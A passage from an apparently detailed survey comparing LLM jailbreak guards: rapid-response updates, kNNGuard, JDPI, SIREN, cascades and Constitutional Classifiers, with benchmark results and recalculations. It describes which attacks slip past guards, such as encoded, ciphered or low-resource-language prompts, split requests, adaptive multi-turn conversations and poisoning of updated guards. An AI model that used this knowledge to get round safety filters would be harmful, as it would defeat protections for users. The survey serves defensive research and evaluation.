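4. The developer sets the threshold so that the whole system refuses about as often as before.

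After this update, the attack success rate, averaged over three protected models, fell by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on new attempts that used the same strategies and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on altered versions of those strategies.

Most of the benefit came from the machine-written imitations. Peng and colleagues also trained a guard on the original examples alone, repeated to make the training set the same size. Across both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded against that guard, compared with about 1.3% against the guard trained on imitations. The variety of the examples therefore mattered, not just their number. The update needs up to 6,000 machine-written examples in addition to the six found by humans.

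Another method, which needs less compute, had a language model write text patterns that match the known jailbreaks. With one example per strategy, it also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered versions. A classifier on sentence embeddings had the same weakness.

Every test attack used one of the six strategies in the training data or a variant of one. The results show that a guard can learn a family of attacks from one member, which MoJE's experts did not do. They don't show that the guard can recognize harm in general, because no test used an entirely new strategy. The rate of extra refusals was probably low partly because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

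The approach also requires someone to notice the first successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can detect harmful answers after users have received them. They warn that rapid response may not be enough if a single answer could cause serious harm, because the update comes too late to block that answer.

### From one update to continuous updates

Later projects moved from a single update to repeated updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argued for guards that keep updating as new attacks appear, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that its developers updated over six rounds in production. Each round starts from a confirmed failure. One software agent writes pairs of harmful and harmless examples aimed at that failure. A second screens them and focuses the training on cases the current guard gets wrong. A third trains the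 new version and chooses the next step.

The harmless half of each pair matters because if a disguise appears only in attacks, the guard may learn to flag the disguise itself. The rounds covered three jailbreak techniques and three categories of harm that were new to the guard.

*DARWIN* (2026) trains its guard continuously, without waiting for real failures, on attacks from an automated attacker that also keeps changing. It reports an average recall of 95.0% on nine benchmarks. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, and an automated attacker may miss methods that people would find.

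A guard updated by rapid response is vulnerable to false examples, as LiSA is. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that tampering can make such a guard fail severely in a chosen subject area.

### A bank of 100 prompts

In July 2026, the AI security company Mindgard announced a guard that needs only 100 examples and no training. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026) present the research behind it in *kNNGuard*. The name refers to k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies an item by the labels of the k most similar examples.

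The developer collects a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts and runs each through an ordinary language model. The software stores the model's hidden states at several layers. A new prompt goes through the same model, and the software finds the stored prompts with the most similar hidden states. At each layer, the risk score is:

score = Σ(y ÷ d) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ d)

Here y is 1 for an unsafe neighbour and 0 for a safe one, d is the neighbour's distance from the new prompt, and the sums run over the nearest neighbours. Suppose there are two unsafe neighbours, at distances of 0.2 and 0.4, and one safe neighbour at 0.2. The score is (5 + 2.5) ÷ (5 + 2.5 + 5) = 0.6. The standard version uses 13 neighbours and nine layers, and gives more weight to layers that separate the two halves of the bank well. It then combines this score with a similar one from sentence embeddings, relying on whichever score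 has clearly higher confidence.

In *kNNGuard* (2026), Mindgard reports that its own guard averaged an F1 of 87.4 over six areas. Three of these mainly test whether a prompt or output belongs to a topic, such as coding or medicine, and kNNGuard scored 99.1, 99.3 and 95.3 on them. If the overall figure is a simple average, the other three areas (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) average only about 77. A hundred examples are apparently enough to recognise a topic but give a much weaker defence against attacks.

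The advertised time saving is also overstated. Mindgard compares 7.95 seconds to build the bank with nearly seven hours to fine-tune a model, a ratio of about 3,000, but the fine-tuning used far more data. Building a bank from 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, about 60 times faster than the 6.97 hours of fine-tuning on the same base model. These times exclude finding and labeling the examples, which may take longer than the computation.

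A small bank can also fail on prompts that differ from its examples in length rather than topic. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested kNNGuard on harmful-content moderation with a bank of short prompts. Averaged over two models, the hidden-state score had a ROC-AUC of 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens, but 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, which is little better than guessing. Hidden states shift as a text gets longer, so those of a long prompt are far from those of every short example, regardless of the prompt's content.

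Adding a second bank of 100 longer prompts raised the hidden-state score's ROC-AUC on long prompts to 0.722, and checking each prompt at regular intervals rather than only at its end raised it to 0.828. Ronchetti did not test jailbreaks, but jailbreak templates can also be long, so a developer would be wise to include some in the bank.

### JDPI: comparing a prompt with prototypes

A guard can also compare a prompt with prototypes, which are averages of many similar examples. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built a guard of this type called JDPI:

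1. They trained a sentence-embedding model further on pairs of labelled examples. This contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of two harmful or two harmless texts, and pushes apart those of a harmful and a harmless text.
2. They sorted the harmful examples into groups with k-means, the algorithm CREST uses to group languages, and did the same with the harmless ones. The centre of each group is a prototype.
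3. For a new input, the software measures the distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and to the nearest harmless one, d_b.

It then converts the two distances into a score:

score = exp(−d_h ÷ T) ÷ [exp(−d_h ÷ T) + exp(−d_b ÷ T)]

The constant T sets how sharply the score responds to the difference between d_h and d_b. If d_h is 0.2, d_b is 0.5 and T is 0.3, the score is 0.73.

Qiu and Li compared JDPI with a logistic regression on the same embeddings.

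| Dataset | Labels, classifier | Labels, JDPI | Accuracy, classifier | Accuracy, JDPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 51,846 | 15,846 | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 47,994 | 11,994 | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| BeaverTails | 51,846 | 15,846 | 82.2% | 80.5% |
| TomGibbs | 4,368 | 1,488 | 95.3% | 89.7% |

JDPI used 66% to 75% fewer labels and lost little accuracy except on TomGibbs, a set of jailbreaks written both as single prompts and as conversations. But the whole reduction comes from leaving out examples (36,000 on the larger datasets) that served only to train the classifier. Qiu and Li don't report how well a classifier performs when trained on the smaller set that JDPI used for its prototypes. It might have done equally well, in which case prototypes would save no labels.

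JDPI may need fewer labels than the table suggests, since at least half of them served only to choose T and the threshold. Most of the rest are harder to do without, because contrastive training, which raised JDPI's accuracy by 9 to 18 points, depends on labels.

The guard's accuracy fell sharply on datasets it had not trained on. Across 12 pairs of different training and test datasets, JDPI averaged 71.9% and the classifier 70.3%. After training on WildJailbreak, JDPI classified 61% of BeaverTails correctly, compared with the 55% it would have scored by labelling everything harmful. Its prototypes, like MoJE's experts, seem to reflect the training dataset more than a general concept.

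JDPI's largest lead, on TomGibbs conversations, comes mostly from how the thresholds were set. When one flagged turn was enough to block a conversation, JDPI was right 89% of the time and the classifier 63%. But the classifier had flagged every conversation, because its threshold had been set on complete prompts. JDPI also flagged every conversation until a further stage of training changed its embeddings and its threshold. A developer therefore needs some labelled examples in the right format even if the guard already recognises the attack.

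In principle, a developer could add a new attack to JDPI as one more prototype. Qiu and Li did not test this. It would work only if the embedding model already placed examples of the attack close together and away from harmless text.

### SIREN: fewer parameters, not fewer examples

Like kNNGuard, SIREN uses the activations (internal numbers) of an ordinary language model, but it trains a detector on them. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text, separately for each layer. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. The activations that keep large weights are the useful ones, which the paper calls safety neurons. A small neural network then classifies the text using the safety neurons from all layers, with more weight on the layers that did best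 alone.

A detector needs only a small share of the model's activations. In a one-billion-parameter model, a detector using 571 of the 32,706 activations had an average F1 of 84.0, and one using 4,214 had an average of 85.8.

On a model with four billion parameters, SIREN trains only 14 million, and Jiao and colleagues report 250 times fewer trainable parameters than Qwen3Guard 4B. The smaller detector reduces the computation needed for training, which took six hours on one high-end GPU, but not the amount of data. SIREN used 236,528 labelled examples, nearly twice as many as GuardReasoner. Each check still has to run all four billion parameters, unless SIREN can use the activations that the protected model already produces while processing the prompt. That requires access to the model's internals, which outside developers don't have for closed models.

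SIREN averaged 86.7 across seven benchmarks, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard 4B, but SIREN had trained on part of each benchmark. More than half of its lead comes from OpenAI's moderation set. The version of SIREN built on an 8B Llama model beat Llama Guard 3 by an average of 11 points on an unfamiliar benchmark of AI-written reasoning, which is better evidence that its features carry over to new material.

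Jiao and colleagues varied the number of neurons but not the number of training examples. SIREN might need far fewer labels than it was trained on, since the language model has already learned much of what the task requires, but this remains untested.

### What each design needs

The counts below mix human labels with machine-written text, so a smaller number doesn't always mean less work for people. The last column describes the update each design allows, though developers have not tested all of these updates.

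| Guard | Training data | Number of examples | What a new attack requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoJE | Labelled attacks and harmless prompts | About 2,150 attacks and 47,000 harmless prompts | Examples of the attack and one new classifier |
| Llama Guard | Prompts and responses labelled by Meta's testers | About 10,500 | Sometimes nothing; a new category for a new harm, or more fine-tuning for a new disguise |
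| GuardReasoner | Existing labels with reasoning written by GPT-4o | 127,544 | New labels, new written reasoning and more training |
| RSafe | Existing labels, without written reasoning | About 10,000 | A new category for a new harm, or more training for a new disguise |
| CREST | English examples, machine-translated into 12 other languages | About 30,000 in each language | New examples, translations and more training |
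| LiSA | Mistakes reported during use | Five consistent reports for a broad rule | New reports, but no retraining |
| Llama Guard 2 with rapid response | One jailbreak per strategy, machine-written imitations and harmless prompts | 1 jailbreak and up to 1,000 imitations per strategy | One successful jailbreak, new imitations and fine-tuning |
| kNNGuard | A bank of labelled prompts, with no training | 100 | New prompts in the bank, similar in length to the attack |
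| JDPI | Labelled examples from one dataset | 1,488 to 15,846 | New labels and prototypes, and probably more training of the embedding model |
| SIREN | Labels from seven public datasets | 236,528 | New labels and retraining of the small detector |

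## How do guards compare under the same jailbreak tests?

Most results so far come from developers who tested their own guards on attacks and harmless prompts they chose. Several research groups have compared multiple guards on the same prompts. In these shared tests, the better guards stop most published attacks, but the rankings change between studies. For example, Meta's Prompt Guard flags almost no harmless prompts in one study and all of them in another.

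### Nine guards, nine attacks and two protected models

Wang and colleagues first sorted 45 published defences along six dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Stage | before, during or after the protected model's run |
| Mechanism | fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model |
| Unit of analysis | single tokens, a whole prompt or response, or a session |
| Reaction | judges the text as it is, or alters it first |
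| Access | works with closed models, or needs the protected model's internals |
| Explanation | gives reasons for a verdict, or doesn't |

They then tested nine of the defences in 13 set-ups. Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner each ran once on prompts and once on responses, and a guard called SelfDefend ran with two sets of instructions. MoJE is in the taxonomy but was not tested, so the results can't show whether n-gram filters would still miss most attacks from unseen sources.

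The guards protected Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, an older open model with weaker safety training. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. For harmless prompts, Wang and colleagues used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 from OR-Bench, a set of safe questions that look toxic.

The tests measured security by attack success rate and pass rate, efficiency by extra delay and GPU memory, and utility by false positive rate. The table gives attack success rates in percent for guards that check the prompt. The first seven columns of figures are for Vicuna, and the averages cover all nine attacks.

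| Guard | Shared templates | Appended strings | Refined by a second model | Split into pieces | Bengali | Fixed conversations | Adaptive conversations | Average, Vicuna | Average, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 89 | 53 | 78 | 25 | 24 | 96 | 62 | 24 |
| Llama Guard | 19 | 37 | 63 | 65 | 25 | 22 | 97 | 51 | 23 |
| Prompt Guard | 0 | 2 | 57 | 77 | 25 | 24 | 98 | 34 | 16 |
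| SelfDefend, intent version | 6 | 8 | 14 | 1 | 13 | 16 | 96 | 20 | 15 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 4 | 33 | 19 | 15 | 92 | 18 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 6 | 14 | 94 | 16 | 13 |

(The paper prints an average of 64.9% for Vicuna without a guard, but the nine rates behind it average 62.3%.)

GuardReasoner was the most effective guard across attack types. When it checked prompts, no attack except the adaptive conversations succeeded more than 15% of the time on either model. WildGuard did almost as well, and most of the difference came from requests split into pieces and requests in Bengali. Prompt Guard stopped nearly all the shared templates and appended strings, but it was almost useless against attacks without an obvious jailbreak form.

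A guard's results also depend on the model it protects. Prompt Guard let through about 60% of the attack prompts in both tests. Llama 3 refused most of these itself, so Prompt Guard was only 3 points behind GuardReasoner on Llama 3, compared with 19 points on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff, a defence that depends on the protected model's internals, had an attack success rate of 15% on Llama 3 and 41% on Vicuna.

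Every guard did badly against the adaptive conversations, in which a team of language models plans an attack over several turns and revises it. These attacks succeeded 90% to 99% of the time on Vicuna in all 13 set-ups. On Llama 3, Gradient Cuff held the success rate to 64%, but no other guard got it below 85%. GuardReasoner blocked nearly all the other attacks, and without the adaptive conversations its average attack success rate would fall to about 4% on Llama 3 and 6% on Vicuna.

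Checking responses instead of prompts worked better against some attacks and worse against others. When attacks split requests to Vicuna into pieces, 15% succeeded against GuardReasoner's prompt check and 4% against its response check. When attacks automatically varied known jailbreak templates, 4% succeeded against the prompt check and 48% against the response check.

### A ranking that rewards having no guard

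Wang and colleagues also combined their five measures into one ranking. They rescaled each measure so that the best guard scored 1 and the worst scored 0, then took the average:

score on one measure = (worst value − guard's value) ÷ (worst value − best value)

For example, the highest average attack success rate on Llama 3 was 30.3% and the lowest was 13.5%. Prompt Guard's rate was 16.3%, so it scored (30.3 − 16.3) ÷ (30.3 − 13.5) = 0.83.

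Prompt Guard came first overall, also with 0.83. GuardReasoner's prompt check came last with 0.51, despite having the lowest attack success rate, because it was slow and used the most memory. Running no guard would score about 0.67 by the same formula, ahead of seven of the 13 set-ups. It would stop no attacks, but it would add no delay, use no memory and raise no false alarms.

The pass rate also distorts the ranking. For prompt checks, it includes attacks that the protected model then refuses, but for response checks it doesn't. GuardReasoner's pass rates on Llama 3, 28% for prompts and 14% for responses, are therefore not directly comparable.

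The separate measures are more useful. On OR-Bench, the direct version of SelfDefend flagged 22% of the harmless prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it checked prompts alone and less than 5% when it also checked the responses. GuardReasoner's rescaled score implies a rate of about 10% for its prompt check, assuming the lowest rate in the test was close to zero. Its low attack success rate therefore came with a false alarm rate far above the 1% limit in the Apple study, at least on questions chosen to look toxic.

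### How many successful attacks also pass the filters?

Xin and colleagues tested whether attacks that succeed against a model also get past filters on its prompts and responses. They used ten attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The six filters were OpenAI's moderation tool, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, InjecGuard (a small detector of planted instructions), GradSafe (which analyses a model's gradients) and o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI.

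Their main tables aren't quite enough to answer the question, because the pass rates include attacks that the model refused. But the two published rates do limit the share of attacks that both succeed against the model and pass the filters. If a share *a* succeeds against the model and a share *p* passes the filters, the share that does both is at least *a* + *p* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *p*.

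| Attack on Mistral 7B | Beat the model | Passed OpenAI's moderation tool | Passed Llama Guard | Passed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates improved by a search algorithm | 98% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| Several rewrites by a second model, with weak ones discarded | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| Repeated rewrites by a second model | 94% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Template with an optimised ending | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
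| Request split into pieces | 67% | 29% | 26% | 2% |
| Request disguised as a programming task | 42% | 64% | 20% | 0% |

In the first row, between 11% and 13% of all attempts got past both Mistral and Llama Guard. The range for the programming disguise is too wide to be useful, since between 6% and 42% of attempts could have gotten past both Mistral and OpenAI's moderation tool.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack can be detected by at least one filter. Prompt Guard and o3 let through the smallest share of attacks, but Prompt Guard also flagged all 417 harmless prompts. o3 flagged 14% of them and took about seven seconds per case. Llama Guard flagged 6% and took 0.03 seconds, so it was more practical even though it let more attacks through. Typical false alarms included an account of a school shooting and questions about the history of bomb technology.

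Some of the published rates can't be right. For one attack on GPT-4o, Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the prompts, so at most 1% could have passed, but the published pass rate is 29%. The Mistral figures above have no such contradictions.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on attacks that had drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3 6B, a model with weak safety training. The guards checked both the prompts and the responses. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 54.5% of these attacks, Llama Guard 4 missed 35.2%, and the paper's own guard missed 11.5%. Llama Guard 4's response check flagged only 14% of the cases that its prompt check had missed.

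### GuardrailAgent's false alarms

GuardrailAgent compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack strategies. A second agent compares the protected model's response with known harmful responses. If the second agent catches an attack that the first one missed, the system stores the prompt. The guard started with no stored examples, and its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after it processed about 90 attacks.

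Chang and colleagues compared it with three other guards on more than 1,400 harmful prompts. The guards protected ChatGLM3 6B, Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers chose because their own protection was weak. The harmless prompts were 900 safe instructions written by ChatGPT-5, to which the researchers added role-play versions of 100 of them.

The first two columns below give the published results. The recall figures come from tests in which the guards protected ChatGLM3. The other columns show what these rates would give for a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, as in the earlier example.

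| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.9% | 1.6% | 939 | about 16,000 | 6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 0.1% | 720 | about 1,000 | 42% |
| Prompt Guard, prompts only | 53.5% | 0.6% | 535 | about 6,000 | 8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 39.6% | 2.2% | 396 | about 22,000 | 2% |

GuardrailAgent has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 4 on the study's mix of prompts (95.8 compared with 83.5), but that mix contains more attacks than harmless prompts. On ordinary traffic, GuardrailAgent would catch 219 more attacks per million prompts and raise about 15,000 more false alarms. Llama Guard 4's false-alarm rate is based on one false alarm in 1,000 prompts, so the true rate could be close to 0.6%. Even then, about 11% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

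GuardrailAgent is also expensive. A harmless prompt normally passes through both agents, which takes about ten seconds and costs $0.009, or $9,000 per million prompts. The fine-tuned Gemma guard in the earlier CPU and GPU comparison cost about $14 per million.

Its stored examples probably help most with familiar templates. It caught every prompt based on two well-known shared templates, but only 70% to 91% of prompts that a second language model had refined. Its library came from widely used jailbreak collections, which gave it an advantage in this comparison over guards that had no such examples.

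### What obfuscation does to existing guards

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied ten published attacks to 1,879 harmful requests. Three of the attacks disguise the request by encoding the text, using a simple cipher or translating it into Zulu. They tested the guards on prompts alone, without a protected model.

Llama Guard 3 caught 81.6% of the plain requests but only 57.5% of the attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 76.6% to 39.2%. Three of the ten attack types, all forms of obfuscation, account for about 85% of Llama Guard's drop. It caught 2.6% of the encoded requests, 4.8% of those in cipher and 32.7% of those in Zulu. On the other seven types, it still caught about 76%.

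DecipherGuard tries to decode or translate a prompt before passing it to Llama Guard 3. Yang and colleagues also trained a small set of add-on weights for the guard on 940 attack prompts, which included examples of the ten attacks used in the test. Llama Guard 3 alone caught 57.7% of the attack prompts in the test. Decoding alone raised this to 76.2%, the add-on weights alone to 92.3%, and the two together to 94.1%. Decoding added less than two points once the guard had trained on these attacks.

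They describe DecipherGuard as reducing false alarms, but their own scores imply the opposite. Their overall measure is:

overall performance = √[recall × (1 − false positive rate)]

Llama Guard scored 75.88% with a recall of 57.65%, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.1%, or two or three false alarms on the 2,000 harmless prompts in the test. DecipherGuard scored 96.44% with a recall of 94.05%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%, or about 22 false alarms.

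To succeed, an obfuscated prompt must pass the guard and then draw a harmful answer from the protected model. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard let through every Bengali request, but only 4% drew a fully harmful answer from Llama 3, compared with 25% from Vicuna. A model that understands more languages and encodings could be at greater risk.

Newer guards may handle some of these attacks better. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught all the encoded requests when a flag on either the prompt or the response counted as a catch. OpenAI's moderation tool and Prompt Guard caught none.

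### Guards for household robots

For a robot, the main concern is whether an attack causes physical harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* tested six guards with the same agent in a simulated home. The agent received 300 dangerous instructions under each of five attacks, and 300 safe household tasks. Some guards checked the instruction, some the agent's plan, and others each action just before the agent carried it out.

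The bypass rate is the share of dangerous runs in which the guard never intervened. The hazard rate is the share in which the harm happened in the simulator. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guard, the hazard rate was 47.7%.

| Guard | Bypass, text only | Hazard, text only | Bypass, text and image | Hazard, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, on instructions | 40.0% | 20.1% | 54.5% | 28.6% |
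| Llama Guard 3 Vision, on plans | 44.4% | 21.2% | 66.1% | 34.1% |
| EMBGuard, on instructions | 33.1% | 19.7% | 64.1% | 32.4% |
| EMBGuard, on plans | 38.0% | 19.6% | 66.2% | 31.2% |
| RoboGuard, on plans | 82.1% | 23.9% | – | – |

Even the best of these set-ups allowed harm in about one run in five. Adding the robot's camera image made both vision guards worse, although the image could reveal dangers such as a candle near a curtain. The researchers suggest that combining the image with the text weakened the warning signs in the text. A guard that supports images therefore needs testing to see whether they improve its performance.

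RoboGuard checks plans against written rules and can ask the agent for a safer plan. It intervened in only 18% of the dangerous runs, but the hazard rate fell by 24 percentage points, so something else must have contributed, perhaps chance differences between runs.

No guard in the study was best on safety, false alarms and speed together. Guards based purely on written rules added almost no delay, while those that called a language model were the slowest. Guards that check individual actions may stop a dangerous sequence only after the agent has completed part of it.

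### Why the rankings disagree

Prompt Guard's results on harmless prompts show how much the test design matters.

| Study | Harmless prompts | Share that Prompt Guard flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 1,000 instructions, some with role play | 0.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 questions that look toxic | about 2%, implied by its rescaled score |
| Xin and colleagues | 417 questions on sensitive topics | 100% |
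| Majhi and colleagues | 100 prompts from unseen sources | 100% |

The choice of prompts can't explain all of this, because the questions that look toxic caused few false alarms. How researchers use the guard's labels is a more likely cause. Prompt Guard gives separate scores for "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak". Xin and colleagues added the injection and jailbreak scores and flagged a prompt if the total reached 0.99. If the injection score is high for many ordinary instructions, researchers who count only the jailbreak score would find far fewer false alarms.

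Thresholds can change a result just as much. A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plain harmful requests, and their filter caught only 4% of attacks on Llama 3 and 11% of those on Vicuna. Yang and colleagues set theirs to allow about 1% false alarms, and their filter caught 29% of attacks. The two studies also used different attacks, so the threshold may explain only part of the gap.

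The same guard name can also refer to different models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard missed 85% of the prompts that split a request into pieces for Vicuna, compared with 41% in tests by Xin and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used the original Llama Guard, while Xin and colleagues linked to version 3. Each team also generated its own attack prompts, for a different size of Vicuna.

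The choice of attacks can reverse how guards rank. GuardReasoner beat WildGuard on the nine attacks here, but in the IntentionReasoner study it did worse than WildGuard against a single disguise.

Finally, researchers often have a stake in the outcome. Yang and colleagues trained DecipherGuard on the same ten kinds of attack used to test it, while the other guards had no such training. Even the SoK comparison isn't fully independent, because Wang and several co-authors also developed SelfDefend, which came third in their combined ranking. A comparison by a team with no guard of its own would be stronger evidence, though the overlap doesn't mean they favoured SelfDefend.

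### Complete systems and adaptive attackers

The AI Security Leaderboard of August 2026 compares complete commercial systems, which is closer to what a real attacker faces than a test on Vicuna. It lists no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The leaderboard can't show how much of the difference comes from the guards. Claude Fable 5 might resist an attack because a guard blocks it, the model refuses, or both. Separating these causes would require testing the same model with its guard switched off, which outsiders usually can't do. A result of zero also depends on how long and how skilfully people searched for jailbreaks, as Anthropic's red-teaming showed.

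Attackers who optimise against a known guard succeed more often than fixed tests suggest, and the results on conversations fit this pattern. Llama Guard let through only 4% of the gradually escalating conversations that Xin and colleagues had prepared for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. In the SoK comparison, adaptive conversations succeeded more than 90% of the time against most guards. The two tests used different attacks and models, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

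Chang and colleagues reported an exception. When they reworded attacks to look less like GuardrailAgent's stored examples, more of them got past the check that compares prompts with those examples, but the guard's overall detection of prompts improved. However, the rewording targeted only this check, and a determined attacker would also try to get past the guard's other prompt check.

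## What is gained by running several guards in sequence?

Each kind of guard has its own weaknesses, so developers often combine several. In the simplest arrangement, any guard can block a text by itself. An attack then has to get past all of them, but their false alarms add up, as they do with MoJE's experts. In a cascade, a guard that needs little compute handles most of the traffic and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more.

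Suppose two guards each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, and their errors are independent. If either guard can block a text, together they catch 99% of attacks and wrongly flag about 2% of harmless texts. If the second guard checks only what the first flags, and the system blocks only what both flag, they catch 81% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless texts.

The developer can recover the lost recall by lowering the first guard's threshold. If the first guard then flags 99% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts, the pair catches 89% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. With one attack per thousand prompts, as in the earlier example, 47% of blocked prompts would be attacks, compared with 8% for one guard alone.

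Real guards do worse than this because their errors overlap. A harmless question about poisons that fools the first guard is more likely than an ordinary question to fool the second. The overlap should be smaller between guards of different kinds. On familiar data, Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the errors made by either their word-counting support vector machine (SVM) or the neural model Mamba were made by both.

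### What a cascade costs

Every text goes through the first stage, and a share p goes on to the second, so the average cost is:

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of checking one text at each stage. The table applies this to the estimated prices per million requests from the earlier comparison of n-gram filters and neural guards.

| First stage | Second stage | Share passed on | Cascade | Second stage alone |
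|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, $0.17 | Gemma, $13.54 | 20% | $2.88 | $13.54 |
| SVM, $0.17 | Gemma, $13.54 | 50% | $6.94 | $13.54 |
| LightGBM, $2.77 | Gemma, $13.54 | 20% | $5.48 | $13.54 |
| LightGBM, $2.77 | Mamba, $6.80 | 20% | $4.13 | $6.80 |

A cascade saves money only if p is below 1 − c₁ ÷ c₂. That limit is 99% for the SVM with Gemma, but 59% for LightGBM with Mamba. Majhi and colleagues exceeded it unintentionally when they applied their pipeline to toxic comments. LightGBM was unsure about 99.5% of them, so nearly all went through both stages. By the formula, this would cost about $9.54 per million, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone.

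The formula also assumes that the service pays only for the computing time it uses. At 48.5 milliseconds per request, one GPU running Gemma can check about 74,000 requests an hour. A service with less traffic than that needs one GPU with or without a cascade, so it would save no money by sending Gemma fewer requests.

### GuardChain and the attacks that never reach the second stage

A cascade's main weakness is that the second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage confidently passes. In GuardChain, a pipeline built by Majhi and colleagues, a filter first looks for fixed text patterns, such as signs of planted instructions. LightGBM then scores the remaining prompts, blocks those above 0.65, passes those below 0.35, and sends only the rest to Mamba.

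| F1 score | LightGBM alone | Pattern filter and LightGBM | Full GuardChain | Mamba alone | Share decided by Mamba in GuardChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0.968 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.960 | 1.9% |
| Obfuscated data | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.927 | 3.8% |
| Unseen sources | 0.412 | 0.435 | 0.573 | 0.981 | 20.3% |

On familiar data, LightGBM decides 80% of the traffic and the pattern filter decides 18%. But the full pipeline does worse than LightGBM alone, and performance drops as soon as the pattern filter is added. If LightGBM kept the same threshold, the filter must have raised false alarms from 68 to at least 470 among 2,756 harmless prompts. In an appendix, a cascade of LightGBM and Mamba, described without the filter, scored 0.971, which supports this explanation. A first stage that can block prompts needs to be accurate because no later stage reviews the prompts it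 blocks.

Adding Mamba to GuardChain raised recall on unseen sources from 28% to 40%. The full pipeline still missed 1,910 of the 3,196 attacks, while Mamba alone missed about 80, so at least 1,830 attacks got through because Mamba never received them. However, GuardChain wrongly flagged 7 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 42 for Mamba alone. If Mamba had already seen these sources in training, a second stage that hadn't would recover fewer attacks.

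The F1 of 0.573 on unseen sources depends on the width of the band of doubtful scores. It was only 0.478 with a band from 0.45 to 0.55. The paper is inconsistent about where the band lies. Its formula centres the band on 0.5, but its explanation of the toxicity result centres it on LightGBM's tuned threshold. That threshold was 0.38 for unseen sources in one version of LightGBM, which would put the band between 0.23 and 0.53.

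Widening the band sends more of the first stage's mistakes to the second stage, but it costs more. In an appendix, Majhi and colleagues tested this on obfuscated text, using first stages that handled it poorly. With the SVM first, widening the band from 0.05 to 0.35 on each side of the centre raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.82, but the share of requests sent to Mamba rose from 6% to 55%. With the wider band, the cascade would cost about $3.88 per million requests, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone, which scores 0.93.

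They also trained a small classifier to decide which prompts to send to Mamba. On familiar data, this setup reached an F1 of 0.980 while sending only 1.1% of prompts. On obfuscated text, it sent 0.4% and its F1 was 0.31, slightly worse than LightGBM alone. The classifier had learned when to rely on LightGBM from familiar prompts, and what it learned did not hold for obfuscated ones.

The published saving is slightly too large as well. Majhi and colleagues estimate that GuardChain costs $3.58 per million requests on unseen sources, but this leaves out the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts that go on to Mamba. Including it gives about $4.15, so the pipeline is 1.6 times cheaper than Mamba alone, rather than the reported 1.9.

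### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system used the simpler arrangement, in which one classifier checked the prompt, another checked the response, and either could block the exchange. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the training data came from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The chemical weapons version lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The harmless list helps the classifiers learn which related subjects to allow.

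Anthropic produced the classifiers in five steps:

1. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, wrote requests for each item on the lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. A second model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Software translated and paraphrased the examples or put them into known jailbreak formats.
4. A language model wrote further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
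5. Anthropic fine-tuned two Claude models on this material and on harmless texts from other sources.

Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the lists and repeating the process. This is much like rapid response, but it starts from a written rule instead of a successful jailbreak.

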